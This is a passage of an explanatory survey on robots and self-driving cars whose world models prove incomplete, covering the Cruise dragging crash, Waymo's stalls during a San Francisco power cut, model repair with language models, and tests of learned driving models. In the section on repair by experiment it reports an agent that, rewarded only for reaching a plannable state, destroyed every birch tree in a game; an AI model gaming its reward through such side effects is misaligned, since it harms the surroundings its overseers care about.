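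Whether to pull over depends on the probability p that someone is under the car. If dragging a person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane, pulling over makes sense only when p is below about one in 10,000. After a flat tyre, p is almost certainly lower than that. If the car may have hit a person, the software needs strong evidence that nobody is underneath before it pulls over. Cruise's sensors had a poor view of the space under the car.

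Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers all 950 copies of the driverless software and describes an update that would have kept the car stationary. The company estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles by then. At the estimated rate, one would expect 0.05 to 0.5 such collisions over that distance, so even a careful team could easily have found no example in its own records.

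California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash and accused the company of failing to disclose the dragging. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, closed its investigation in January 2025. Its *ODI Resume* (2025) records that Cruise had by then issued the recall and stopped operating.

### The San Francisco power cut

Staying still would have been the right default in the Cruise crash, but it was the problem in San Francisco on December 20, 2025. A fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, traffic lights went dark, and Waymo cars stopped at intersections and in traffic lanes while they waited for human help.

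A dark traffic light was a modelled scenario for these cars. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they treat one as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But a car sometimes sends a person a request to confirm that it should proceed. This is a form of remote assistance, which is help a person gives a vehicle or robot from a distance. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution during early deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

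According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission, traffic signals began to fail around noon, but the cars had no notable difficulty for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their normal number and answers took longer. At 5:55 p.m., the company suspended its service and sped up parking the cars or returning them to their depots.

A total of 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, an average of nearly two per car. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but this is almost certainly a count of stops rather than cars. Waymo says its count of stops includes cars held up by traffic, so not all of them happened at dark signals. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself.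 The rest are consistent with the SFCTA's count of at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve manually.

The number of stops is a poor measure of the harm, because one car blocking an emergency vehicle can do more damage than many stopped elsewhere. At a January hearing, a Waymo representative acknowledged only a "small number of instances" in which cars had obstructed emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The SFCTA describes at least three. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city leaders also showed video of fire trucks and buses stuck behind Waymo cars.

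The line meant to help emergency crews was also overloaded. City staff called it 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

### Why a shared emergency overwhelms human help

A company can have far fewer remote assistants than cars because cars usually need help at different times. Waymo declined to tell the city how many operators it has for each car, so these numbers are invented. Suppose 800 cars each ask for help once every 100 minutes of driving on average, and an assistant needs 30 seconds per request. The cars then make about eight requests a minute, and ten assistants can answer 20. If the requests are independent, there will be more than 20 in only about one of every 10,000 minutes.

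If a power cut makes each car request help once every 20 minutes of driving, the fleet at first makes 40 requests a minute, twice as many as the staff can answer, and a queue forms. About 250 cars are waiting after 20 minutes. Waiting cars make no new requests, so the queue levels off once requests fall to 20 a minute. By then, 400 cars, half the fleet, are waiting for an average of 20 minutes each.

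The queue could grow even longer because stopped cars slow traffic and cause more requests for help. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. A system that treats each car as a separate case cannot work out that order. Smith also suggests that poor methods for sorting and assigning requests could lengthen delays beyond what a staff shortage would cause. He was speculating about Waymo, but he had seen this problem elsewhere in the industry.

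In this calculation, the staff could keep up with demand if there were ten more assistants or half as many requests per car. Waymo has mainly tried to reduce requests. It can now mark a region as having a power cut, which gives every car there the context that assistants would otherwise supply one request at a time. It has also added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals, so that staff can act before a long queue forms. Both changes are meant to replace separate decisions with one for the whole fleet, which saves time but also spreads any mistake across the fleet.

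Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the disruption looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The cars' software did contain the rule that made them ask for help and wait, but that rule is sensible for one car at one dark signal. The trouble came from applying it to hundreds of cars without allowing for how busy the assistants were. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the episode shows a need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote help.

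A competence-aware system could make the same mistake if its designers gave each request a fixed penalty. Asking for approval added 10 seconds in the earlier example, but with a 20-minute queue it would add 1,200 seconds, and the planner should then prefer almost any safe manoeuvre that needs no approval. To account for this, the robot's model would need to include queue length as a state feature. Better exception handlers also help. On Svegliato and colleagues' route, a 20-minute wait per handover would add four hours to the trip with human help alone and one hour with all three handlers.

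Neither change helps if the power cut also takes down the mobile network, since, as Smith points out, the cars would then have received no assistance. He has argued for years that J3016 should set a minimum standard for the minimal risk condition. In his view, a system that pauses in a live lane in a way a human driver would not is arguably level 3, where a person must be ready to take over, rather than level 4, where the vehicle manages its own fallback.

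Designers therefore have to decide what a vehicle does when nobody answers, and one timeout rule will not suit every request. After a possible collision with a person, the car should stay still until someone answers. At a dark signal, it could treat the intersection as a four-way stop after a set time, as long as its sensors show the way is clear. If it is blocking an ambulance and has not hit anything, it should move out of the way, even if that means abandoning its route. Similarly, whether a warehouse robot that loses contact with its controller should hold its position or clear the aisle depends on whether anyone is working beside it.

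## Repairing and extending the model during operation

A robot that stops safely in front of a fallen carton will stop at the next one too, unless someone changes its model. Model repair means changing a model's preconditions, effects, objects or state features after the model proves wrong. Some failures don't require repair. If a shelf slides off the robot in the aisle, the action descriptions are still correct, and the robot only needs a new plan that starts by picking the shelf up again.

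*LOGIV* (Lu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for such cases that tracks which later actions depend on the result of each completed one. If someone displaces a bridge support that the robot has already placed, the robot puts it back and keeps the rest of its plan. On three tasks with real robots, successful trials rose from 12 to 17 out of 30. But if the robot can't lift a shelf because it is overloaded, and the model has no weight limit, a new plan can include the same lift again.

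### From a one-line correction to a new state feature

The easiest repair corrects an action already in the model, for example by adding the weight limit `(light ?s)` to `pick`. HYDRA also makes this kind of repair when it changes numbers such as a robot's speed.

Adding an action takes more work. Suppose a camera has reported the carton as `(blocked aisle)`, and a designer wants the robot to push it out of the way:

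```
(:action push-aside
  :parameters (?r - robot ?from ?to - location)
  :precondition (and (robot-at ?r ?from) (connected ?from ?to)
                     (blocked ?to) (empty ?r))
  :effect (not (blocked ?to)))
```

The planner now finds a six-step plan in which the robot pushes the carton away from the charger and then carries out the original five steps. Someone also has to program the pushing movement, because describing the push in the model doesn't enable the robot to do it gently.

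A language model can sometimes identify a missing action. In a demonstration in *Enhancing Cognitive Robotics with Commonsense through LLM-Generated Preconditions and Subgoals*, Bachner and Gamliel (2025) deliberately deleted the action that starts a microwave from a soup-heating task, and the planner reported that the task was unsolvable. Given the task and the error, Claude 4.5 Sonnet identified that nothing could turn the microwave on and proposed a suitable action. The system stores each fix permanently, so it would reuse a wrong one whenever the same task came up.

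The `push-aside` action is wrong in this way. If a supervisor closed the aisle for repairs, the model would also show it as `blocked`, and the robot would try to push its way in, perhaps towards the repair workers.

To prevent this, the designer has to add a state feature, such as `(carton-in ?l)`, that distinguishes cartons from closures. The designer then has to make it a precondition of `push-aside` and give the camera software a way to detect it. Old records don't help much because they list blocked aisles without the cause. This is the hardest kind of repair, since the designer must first realise that the model represents two situations as the same state.

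### The smallest change that fits the evidence

When the model's vocabulary is adequate, a program can search for the repair. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026), in *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, define the task in terms of edits that each add or remove one precondition or effect. In the repaired model, every plan known to work must reach its goal, and every plan known to fail must stop at the action where it is supposed to fail. The search needs both kinds of plan because it could satisfy the failing plans alone by forbidding all lifting, or the working plans alone by deleting every precondition.

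An existing symbolic method runs each recorded plan through the model and lists the edits that could correct each wrong prediction. It then picks the smallest set of edits that corrects every wrong prediction, and repeats the process if those edits make the model wrong about another plan. If several sets are equally small, it picks one arbitrarily.

Such ties arise easily. Suppose the shelf model records weight and battery charge, `pick` requires neither a light shelf nor a charged battery, and the warehouse has two records:

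| Attempt | Light shelf | Charged battery | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `r1` lifts `s7` | Yes | Yes | Succeeds |
| `r2` lifts `s4` | No | No | Fails |

Adding either `(light ?s)` or `(charged ?r)` as a precondition of `pick` rules out the failure and still allows the success. If the program chooses the battery condition, the robot will recharge and then try the overloaded shelf again.

A third lift can help separate the two explanations. If a robot with a low battery lifts a light shelf, a charged battery is unnecessary and the weight explains the failure. If it can't, the battery matters, although the weight may matter too. Lifting an overloaded shelf with a full battery would also help, but it might tip the shelf over.

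### Language models as repairers

The symbolic search does not use the meanings of the names. A person who reads `pick`, `light` and `charged` can draw on experience with lifting things, and a language model may be able to do something similar. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher tested 15 language models, nearly all open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, on 12 standard planning models with randomly added or deleted preconditions and effects.

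One version of the prompt contained only the damaged model, while the other also included the plans that should succeed or fail. The F1 score in the table combines the share of proposed edits that were correct with the share of correct edits that the method found, and a perfect score is 1.

| Method | Recorded plans in the prompt | F1 score | Recorded plans handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic search | Not applicable | 0.49 | 100% |
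| GLM 5.2 | No | 0.87 | 82% |
| GLM 5.2 | Yes | 0.82 | 85% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | No | 0.69 | 65% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Yes | 0.82 | 92% |

These results are for the language models' higher reasoning settings. Language models are improving quickly at this task. At default settings, the best model released in 2025 scored 0.53 and the best from 2026 scored 0.85. The strongest ones now produce repairs much closer to the original model than the symbolic search does, but they don't guarantee that a repair works. On the Thoughtful domain, both GLM 5.2 without the plans and DeepSeek V4 Pro with them produced repairs that handled only 6% of the recorded plans correctly.

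Including the plans helped DeepSeek but lowered GLM's F1 score. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher suggest that reasoning over many long plans at once may be too demanding. They also warn that the planning models are public, so the language models may have seen them in training. They left out a domain with deliberately misleading names. A warehouse model full of predicates such as `flag-7` would probably give a language model less information.

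They recommend having a language model rank the plausible repairs and a symbolic program check them against every recorded plan. For the two lifts above, the check would accept both repairs, so the ranking would decide between them. The prompts did not allow new predicates, so the tests cover only corrections to known actions.

### Keeping more than one repair

A robot can keep every repair that fits the evidence, give each a probability, and choose the action with the best expected outcome. Suppose that exactly one of the two conditions on `pick` is real and both are equally likely. A lift takes one minute, and a worker needs eight minutes to unload part of an overloaded shelf. If the robot charges its battery and tries the shelf, the expected time is 1 + 0.5 × 8 = 5 minutes, compared with eight minutes if it calls the worker immediately.

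The robot could first test whether it can lift a light shelf with a low battery. It would then know whether to lift the overloaded shelf or call the worker, so the expected time would be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 8 = 4.5 minutes plus the time for the test. The test is worthwhile only if it takes less than half a minute. But if a failed lift would also tip the shelf and add another 100 minutes, the expected time for lifting the overloaded shelf without testing first is 55 minutes. A one-minute test is then the best choice, with an expected total of 5.5 minutes.

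Hwang and Won (2026), in *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution*, tried this approach on 24 simulated devices. Each device had two stages, and each stage accepted only certain combinations of four yes-or-no settings. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proposed a rule for each stage from six observations. All 48 proposals fitted the observations, but only 16 were fully correct.

Across 1,536 separate tasks, trusting the proposed rules cost 9,227 units. The cost fell to 9,030 when half the probability went to the proposal and the rest was spread evenly over all the rules that fitted. Low-cost tests reduced it further, to 8,323. When Hwang and Won included the cost of resetting the device and preparing it for each test, testing no longer reduced the total cost on separate tasks.

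Each device then did 64 jobs in a row and learned from the results. Without any tests, treating all the compatible rules as equally likely cost 7,960 units, while favouring the AI's proposal cost 8,500. The controller that favoured the proposal chose a costly backup that always worked more often than the other controller did, so it collected fewer observations. These contradicted only 16 of the 32 wrong proposals, compared with 30 for the controller that treated all rules equally. A wrong repair can persist because a robot that relies on it avoids the actions that would show it is wrong.

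On separate tasks without tests, spreading the probability lowered the cost on eight devices and raised it on nine. These simulations were more forgiving than a warehouse with people in it, because failures only wasted time and the backup always worked.

### Repair by experiment

In *A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds*, Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues describe an agent that runs its own experiments. The agent must craft a pogo stick in a version of Minecraft while competing with another player for materials. It monitors each step of its plan and also uses neural networks to check for unfamiliar images and unusual behaviour by other players.

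If an action has only some of its expected effects, the agent corrects the action's description and makes a new plan. If it has none, the agent can use five strategies:

1. Record that the action has no effect and look for another plan.
2. Repeat the action, in case the failure was a fluke.
3. Guess a missing precondition, such as holding a tool, and try again.
4. Try other actions on the same object, or the same action on a similar object.
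5. Use reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward, to find another way to achieve the effect.

A shelf robot could use the first strategy by fetching the same product from another shelf, and the third by charging its battery before trying again. If it used the last strategy, it would try movements that no designer had planned while next to a heavy shelf.

The team tested the agent on 288 changes to the game, from new objects to wind that pushed players off course. For each change, they did three runs of 50 games, introducing the change after the first 5 to 20 games. A separate evaluation team kept 72 of the changes secret from the developers.

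| Version of the agent | Runs with the change correctly detected | Games completed after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic reasoning only | 83.3% | 64.4% |
| With a network that models other players | 86.1% | 64.0% |
| With reinforcement learning | 84.7% | 66.6% |
| With both | 88.7% | 61.9% |

The version with both additions was the best at detecting changes and the worst at finishing the task. Goel and colleagues think the agent's experiments altered the game and made other players behave differently, and the agent then treated that behaviour as something new to investigate. Results also varied with the type of change. The symbolic version completed 82.9% of games with new objects but only 41.1% of games with environmental changes such as wind.

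These scores combine the secret changes with the 216 that the developers knew about, so they don't measure how well the agent copes with only the secret ones. A separate test of the image detector used only changes unknown to the team. The detector caught 84.9% of the changed games but also raised a false alarm in 29.5% of the ordinary ones.

In one test, the agent could still collect rubber from oak trees but no longer from birches. The symbolic version sometimes tried a birch, failed and gave up. The version with reinforcement learning broke every birch tree in the game, so that the planner had only oaks to choose from. It was rewarded for reaching a state from which the planner could finish the task, regardless of what happened to the trees. A warehouse robot with a similar reward might tip over overloaded shelves so that only light ones were left to fetch.

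Goel and colleagues warn that if actions can't be undone, the agent may make the goal unreachable while exploring. They also say the agent can't handle new concepts. For example, it could learn that some shelves need a different action, but it could not invent the concept `carton-in`.

### Checking a guess before relying on it

HUME, the household system by Xiao and colleagues, builds the experiments into the plan. Asked to deliver a zero-sugar drink to the table, the robot proceeds as follows:

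1. A language model translates the instruction into a formal goal. The goal mentions a drink and the property "zero-sugar", neither of which is in the robot's model.
2. The language model proposes hypotheses, for instance that there is a drink in the fridge and that it is sugar-free. Each comes with the facts to add to the model, any other hypothesis it depends on, and a condition for checking it. The robot can check for the drink when it is standing at the open fridge, and for the sugar when it is holding the can.
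3. A standard planner receives the hypotheses and a checking action for each one. It assumes that every check will succeed. Handling an object with an unconfirmed hypothesis costs 10 instead of 1, so the planner tends to check early.
4. The robot carries out the plan and uses an object detector or a vision-language model for the checks. If a check succeeds, the fact becomes part of the model. If it fails, the language model proposes something else and the planner starts again.

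In the real test, the can in the fridge turned out to be the ordinary version, and the robot found the right one on the kitchen island. HUME can also learn what an action does. To set a microwave to 40 seconds, a robot guessed that one button added ten seconds, pressed it, saw that it added five, and corrected its model.

Xiao and colleagues compared six methods. Each method used either a classical planner or a language model to make plans, and handled hypotheses in one of three ways: it used none, treated them as facts, or required the robot to check them. The tests covered a simulated block-processing task, eight household tasks in five simulated homes, and five tasks in a real home.

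In simulation, the methods without hypotheses consistently failed. Treating the hypotheses as facts helped, and checking them raised success further with both planners. Checking also helped in the real home, but each method had only 15 trials there, so one trial changes its success rate by almost seven percentage points. The researchers also repeated failed movements until they worked and put dropped objects back in place, so these trials tested the planning rather than the whole robot.

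HUME typically failed because a check was wrong. In one case, the robot mistook a fish burger for a chicken burger and carried on with it. The robot's grip could also hide the detail it needed, such as the red button on a remote control. Without checks, a robot might put the first burger it found in the microwave. A language model used as the planner sometimes tried to pick up an object when the gripper was already full.

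HUME also requires the instruction to name every missing concept. Someone who asks for a zero-sugar drink tells the robot that sugar matters. An instruction to fetch shelf `s7` doesn't mention cartons or spills, so nothing in it would prompt HUME to form a hypothesis about either.

### Learning from failed actions

*SCOPE* (Zhan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) relies more on feedback from mistakes. A vision-language model describes the scene in PDDL and writes a plan. A checking program looks for logical errors, such as an unmet precondition, and the robot then tries the plan. The vision-language model uses feedback from both steps to revise the plan and the description. If the robot fails to grasp an object, for example, the system can record that the object is not graspable. The system also stores general lessons about missing conditions for later tasks, and gives more weight to those that have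 fixed a failure.

The team tested SCOPE on simulated household tasks against several systems, including NESYC, which uses a classical planner. These are the shares of tasks completed in the simpler scenes of a simulator called VirtualHome:

| Setting | NESYC | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes except through the robot's actions | 90.1% | 88.2% |
| The scene changes during the task | 77.8% | 85.4% |
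| Tasks keep introducing new properties and dependencies | 56.3% | 87.6% |

The classical planner was slightly better while its model was accurate. Zhan and colleagues report in their introduction an average gain over NESYC of only 11.3% in the last setting. This doesn't match their detailed results, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

HUME tries to confirm a guess before the task depends on it, whereas SCOPE, like the agent Goalie, often learns about a gap in its model because an action has failed. A robot that learned from failure in this way would have to tip over a shelf before it knew that shelves can tip.

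### When the repair causes harm

Safe action model learning avoids this danger by using only recorded successes, but a robot that relies on it can never discover for itself that pushing a carton works. Any robot that experiments takes some risk, and it has to judge that risk with the model it is trying to repair.

A wrong repair may also go unnoticed for a long time. `push-aside` would keep working on cartons until a supervisor closed an aisle. HUME accepts a hypothesis without testing it if the language model gives no condition for checking it. In one example in Xiao and colleagues' prompt, the robot assumes that a toaster toasts whatever is on it.

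SCOPE's results show that a successful plan is weak evidence of a complete and correct model. In the simpler VirtualHome scenes, a classical planner could find a valid plan in 95.8% of tasks, although the descriptions contained only 65.5% of the relevant predicates. Of the predicates that SCOPE added or changed in VirtualHome, 3.7% were false.

Trying a repair in simulation first removes the physical danger and can expose a bad solution. The agent that broke every birch tree did so in a game, where developers could see the damage before using the method on anything valuable. But a simulator that includes closed aisles but not repair workers would not reveal the problem with `push-aside`. Checking a plan only against the symbolic model is an even weaker test. Zhan and colleagues found that using only such checks could widen the gap between the model and the environment. Lu and colleagues note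 that their validated plans agree with the model but may still fail physically.

Another safeguard is to allow only tests that the robot can undo. Most of HUME's checks can be undone, such as opening a fridge, picking up a can and looking at it, or pressing a light switch. Hwang and Won's results show that the effort of resetting things can outweigh the benefit, at least for a single task. The robot also has to know that a test is reversible. Pressing an unlabelled switch is harmless if it controls a lamp, but not if it starts a conveyor belt that someone is cleaning.

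A person can approve each repair before the robot uses it, much as Basich and colleagues' system needs permission to try a new level of autonomy. Symbolic models suit this kind of review because they are short and readable. The whole `push-aside` action fits in five lines, and an engineer who knows about closures could spot the mistake. The reviewer should see the competing repairs too, because two-thirds of GPT-6 Astra's proposals fitted the evidence but were wrong. Reviewers may still miss such errors. Lu and colleagues' design allows for human help, but they left its evaluation to future work.

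Whether a person must approve a repair before the robot uses it could depend on which plans the repair allows. An extra precondition only rules out plans, so the robot could usually adopt it at once and have a person confirm it later. A new action or a deleted precondition permits plans that the robot has never carried out, so a person should approve it first. This rule needs exceptions, because an extra precondition on `move` could leave a robot stuck in front of a fire exit.

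## Whether learned world models remove the problem

A learned world model is a neural network trained on data to predict how an environment will change. Given camera images and a proposed action, it might predict the next few seconds of video, the paths of nearby vehicles, or an internal representation from which a planner can estimate rewards. It needs no list of object classes. If a carton falls into the aisle, the network still receives its pixels, even if no engineer planned for cartons. A network trained on many recordings of boxes might even predict that the robot can push the carton aside, although nobody has written a `push-aside` action.

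Instead of a world model, many driving systems learn a policy that turns sensor data directly into a planned path. Policies and learned world models both replace hand-written symbols with training data, so tests of either show how well that approach handles objects and situations that nobody defined a symbol for.

### What large datasets offer

*The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes a simulator that generates the camera images and lidar data a Waymo car would receive. Waymo built it by adapting Genie 3, a general world model that Google DeepMind trained on a large and varied set of videos. Waymo argues that its own fleet's records provide too little experience to train a simulator on alone. The new simulator can generate scenes the fleet never recorded, including a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. Engineers did not have to program the elephant's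 shape or gait, but someone still had to think of requesting an elephant. Waymo gives no measurements of how realistic these scenes are or how much they improve its cars.

Some networks also do better than others on rare scenes without special preparation. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) compared six published models on such scenes. Nvidia's reasoning model Alpamayo 1.5 had an average manoeuvre score of 4.69, compared with 3.29 and 3.52 for two older end-to-end systems. But another reasoning model scored 3.13, and the only driving world model tested came last with 2.74. Most of the averages were between 3 and 5, which on this scale means ignoring the instruction or driving at the wrong speed.

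Extra training on rare events is another option. *OpenLongTail* (2026) tested two versions of a related Nvidia model, Alpamayo R1, in simulation after this kind of training. Neither collided in scenes with cyclists, uncommon vehicles or roadworks, but both collided in 12.5% of scenes at complex intersections.

Rare situations take many hours of driving to record. For *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) selected about 12 hours of Waymo driving in situations with a frequency below 0.03%. If that is a share of driving time, a fleet would have to drive more than 40,000 hours to record that much. Xu and colleagues add that the usual tests consist mainly of ordinary driving. Many tests are also open-loop, which means they only compare a planned path with a recording and never let the car act on its plan. According to *Lao Siji* (2026), scores from such tests reflect actual driving ability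 only weakly.

### A wall with a road printed on it

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests driving systems by letting them control a car in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It uses 100 pairs of short routes. Both routes in a pair have the same location, road layout and traffic. One contains a standard CARLA scenario, and the other contains the same scenario with a single change, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. The difference between the two results therefore measures the effect of that change. The table shows results for four of the seven learned drivers tested, and for one driver that follows hand-written rules.

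| Driver | Information it receives | Success on familiar routes | Success on changed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| TransFuser++ | Cameras and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions from the simulator | 85.0% | 58.0% |
| PDMLite-F2D (rules) | True data from the simulator | 97.0% | 95.3% |

Across the seven learned drivers, the success rate fell by an average of 22.8% of its original value. PlanT 2.0 received the exact position of every object, so poor sensing can't explain its drop. When trucks, vans or hay bales blocked the whole road and the right response was to stop and wait, its overall score fell by 69.5%, the largest drop of any model compared on these routes. In one of these tests, TransFuser++ detected the vehicle ahead correctly and still planned to drive at full speed. Gerstenecker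 and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned patterns specific to CARLA rather than a general concept of an obstacle.

In another test, a wall blocked the road, in most cases with a full-size picture of a road printed on it. The four strongest learned drivers all scored zero, after scoring close to 100 on the matching familiar routes. TransFuser++ failed too, although it uses lidar, which can measure the distance to a solid surface regardless of what is printed on it.

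The rule-based driver's performance hardly changed, but the researchers had extended its rules to cover the new scenarios. The result therefore shows only that the routes were solvable and that rules work once someone has written the right ones, not that rules generalise better. The learned drivers had mostly trained on a simulator with a small set of objects. A network trained on large real datasets might lose less performance, and Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that their figures apply to public roads.

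### Plausible predictions that are wrong

In *The Safety Challenge of World Models for Embodied AI Agents*, Baraldi, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had six models generate video predictions of driving or robot scenes. Automatic graders scored the videos from 1 to 4 on criteria such as visual quality, consistency over time and physics. The averages ranged from 2.3 to 2.7. Failures included traffic lights floating in the air and a car suddenly appearing from behind a truck. Most of these models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may well do better.

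The team also gave simulated robot arms familiar and new instructions. One model, Octo, put the right object on its target in 16% of the familiar tasks and in none of the new ones. Another, RT-1-X, succeeded in 1.7% of the familiar tasks and 4% of the new ones. Neither model was reliable even on familiar instructions, and only Octo did worse on new ones.

Some errors appear only when a vehicle does something the model did not choose. Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Simulation*, tested the learned traffic simulator TrafficBots V1.5 on 4,393 recorded scenes. They ran each scene once with the model controlling every vehicle, and again with one car repeating its recorded path. They compared the realism of the two runs on nine measures, including speed, collisions and distance to the road edge. In 24.8% of scenes, realism dropped in the second run by more than 0.05, the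 gap between this model and the leader of a public competition.

In one scene the real car stops at a yellow light, and the simulated car behind fails to react and hits it. A driving policy trained in this simulator could learn that stopping at intersections causes crashes. Schofield and colleagues propose making some vehicles follow their recorded paths during training, so that the model learns to predict traffic it doesn't control.

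A network may also make little use of the images it receives. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning Agent-Centric Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving* that several earlier models planned only slightly worse without any camera images. Their design, AgentWorld, represents the scene with a fixed number of slots, each trained to predict either one road user's category, size, position and path or that the slot is empty. This makes the model easier to inspect, but it also brings back a list of categories, and an unfamiliar object may fit none of them.

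### Confident errors and uncertain causes

A model can be confident and statistically accurate yet miss every hazard. Suppose a car makes 10,000 left turns past a parked truck, and a pedestrian steps out from behind the truck in ten of them. A model that predicts a clear road with 99.9% confidence each time is perfectly calibrated, because the road is clear in 9,990 cases, but it is wrong about all ten pedestrians. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, use a similar turn to argue that a model should keep track of unlikely futures that would change the car's decision. They add that better calibration cannot recover a hazard the model does not represent at all.

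The training objective can cause such an omission. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, points out that two situations may look equivalent to a model that predicts reward, yet differ in something needed to choose a safe action. If training rewarded only fast deliveries, it would do little to make a network distinguish hot 3D-printed parts from cold ones. With a symbolic model, an engineer could at least search the predicates and discover that temperature was missing, but a network's internal representation has no such list to search.

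After a failure, engineers may not know whether the world model was wrong or the planner used a good prediction badly. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Dual-Frontier* that watching the agent fail more times may never settle this, because the missing information can concern actions the agent never tried. The engineers then have to test those actions deliberately. The proof applies to symbolic models too. The two shelf lifts left a similar doubt, because a weight limit and a battery condition each fitted both lifts. But once a test has shown which explanation is right, an engineer can correct a symbolic model in one line, whereas correcting a network usually requires more training, which may change its other predictions.

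A model's overall accuracy is also a poor guide to whether a robot should rely on a particular prediction. If the model predicts that a trip will take 30.0 seconds by one aisle and 30.1 by another, an error of 0.2 seconds can make the robot choose the slower aisle, while an error of several metres in the position of a robot at the far end of the building may not affect the choice. Zhu and colleagues therefore let an agent follow its world model only when the predicted advantage exceeds a bound on the relevant error. In tests with software tools, an agent built on the language model Llama-3.1-8B completed 63.5% of tasks on its own, 50.8% when it always followed its world model, and 91.6% with this safeguard.

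### What the general-agents theorem proves

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment. The theorem is too narrow to rule out serious gaps in a sufficiently capable robot's model.

It assumes an environment with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities never change. The agent follows a fixed rule that chooses each action based on its goal and history. For every goal with up to n successive subgoals, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, so δ is the largest fraction by which it may fall short.

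The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. For example, an observer could offer a robot two goals, to slip at most ten times in 100 moves or to slip more than ten times, and record which one it pursues. A competent robot pursues the more achievable goal, so its choice reveals something about how likely it is to slip. By changing the number of slips and noting where the choice switches, the observer can estimate the probability. If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ is the estimate, then

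|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With n = 101 and δ = 0.2, the error for a wheel slip with a probability of 10% is at most about 4.7 percentage points. For an event with a probability of one in 10,000, the bound is about 16 in 10,000, so the robot's model could leave the event out and still satisfy the theorem. The robot would have to be competent at goals with about 100,000 subgoals to bring the bound down to half the event's true probability. Richens and colleagues say that an agent need not learn every rare transition. They also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not learn a world model at all.

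The method was tested on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents mastered longer goals.

The theorem covers new goals only within the same environment. If cartons start falling in a warehouse where none fell before, the transition probabilities have changed and the guarantee no longer applies. Richens and colleagues explain that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge, including knowledge of causes. Their proof also leaves out hidden facts, such as a pedestrian behind a truck, although Zhu and colleagues cite later work that extends the result to partly observed environments. Above all, the theorem assumes that the agent is already competent and does not show that training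 on any particular dataset produces such an agent.

### A learned driver with a rule checker

Developers can also combine the two approaches by letting a network propose actions and having explicit rules check them. *AutoAgent0* (2026) tests a system of this kind around several existing learned drivers, without retraining them. It works as follows:

1. The driver proposes paths for the next few seconds.
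2. A separate detector uses cameras, lidar and radar to list the objects around the car.
3. A rule-based program scores each path against this list and rejects any path that scores below 0.43.
4. If no path passes, a vision-language model chooses from 15 recovery manoeuvres, such as creeping forward, reversing or passing on the left. The program generates paths for that manoeuvre and checks them too.
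5. If they all fail, the vision-language model receives the reasons and chooses again. If its attempts run out, the car brakes.

The score is

collision × road area × pedestrian × (5 × spacing + 5 × progress + 2 × lane) / 12

Most terms are 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Driving into a detected carton makes the collision term zero, which makes the whole score zero. Stopping behind the carton makes only the progress term zero, which leaves a score of 7/12, or 0.58, so the car is allowed to stop. But a path that fails only the spacing check with another vehicle also scores 0.58 and passes. Failing that check with a pedestrian always rules a path out.

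The team ran the system on the Fail2Drive routes with a learned driver called SparseDriveV2 and added the parts one at a time. Success rates are averages over the familiar and changed routes.

| Version | Success rate | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With the rule checker | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With better object detection as well | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With recovery manoeuvres as well | 83.4% | 0.145 |
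| The full system with true object data from the simulator | 90.3% | 0.110 |

The rules alone prevented almost four-fifths of the collisions, but the car finished fewer routes because it could only brake. Recovery manoeuvres got it moving again but led to some extra collisions. On a sample of 34 routes, making the threshold stricter by raising it from 0.43 to 0.84 eliminated collisions, but the car ran out of time on 12 routes instead of 2.

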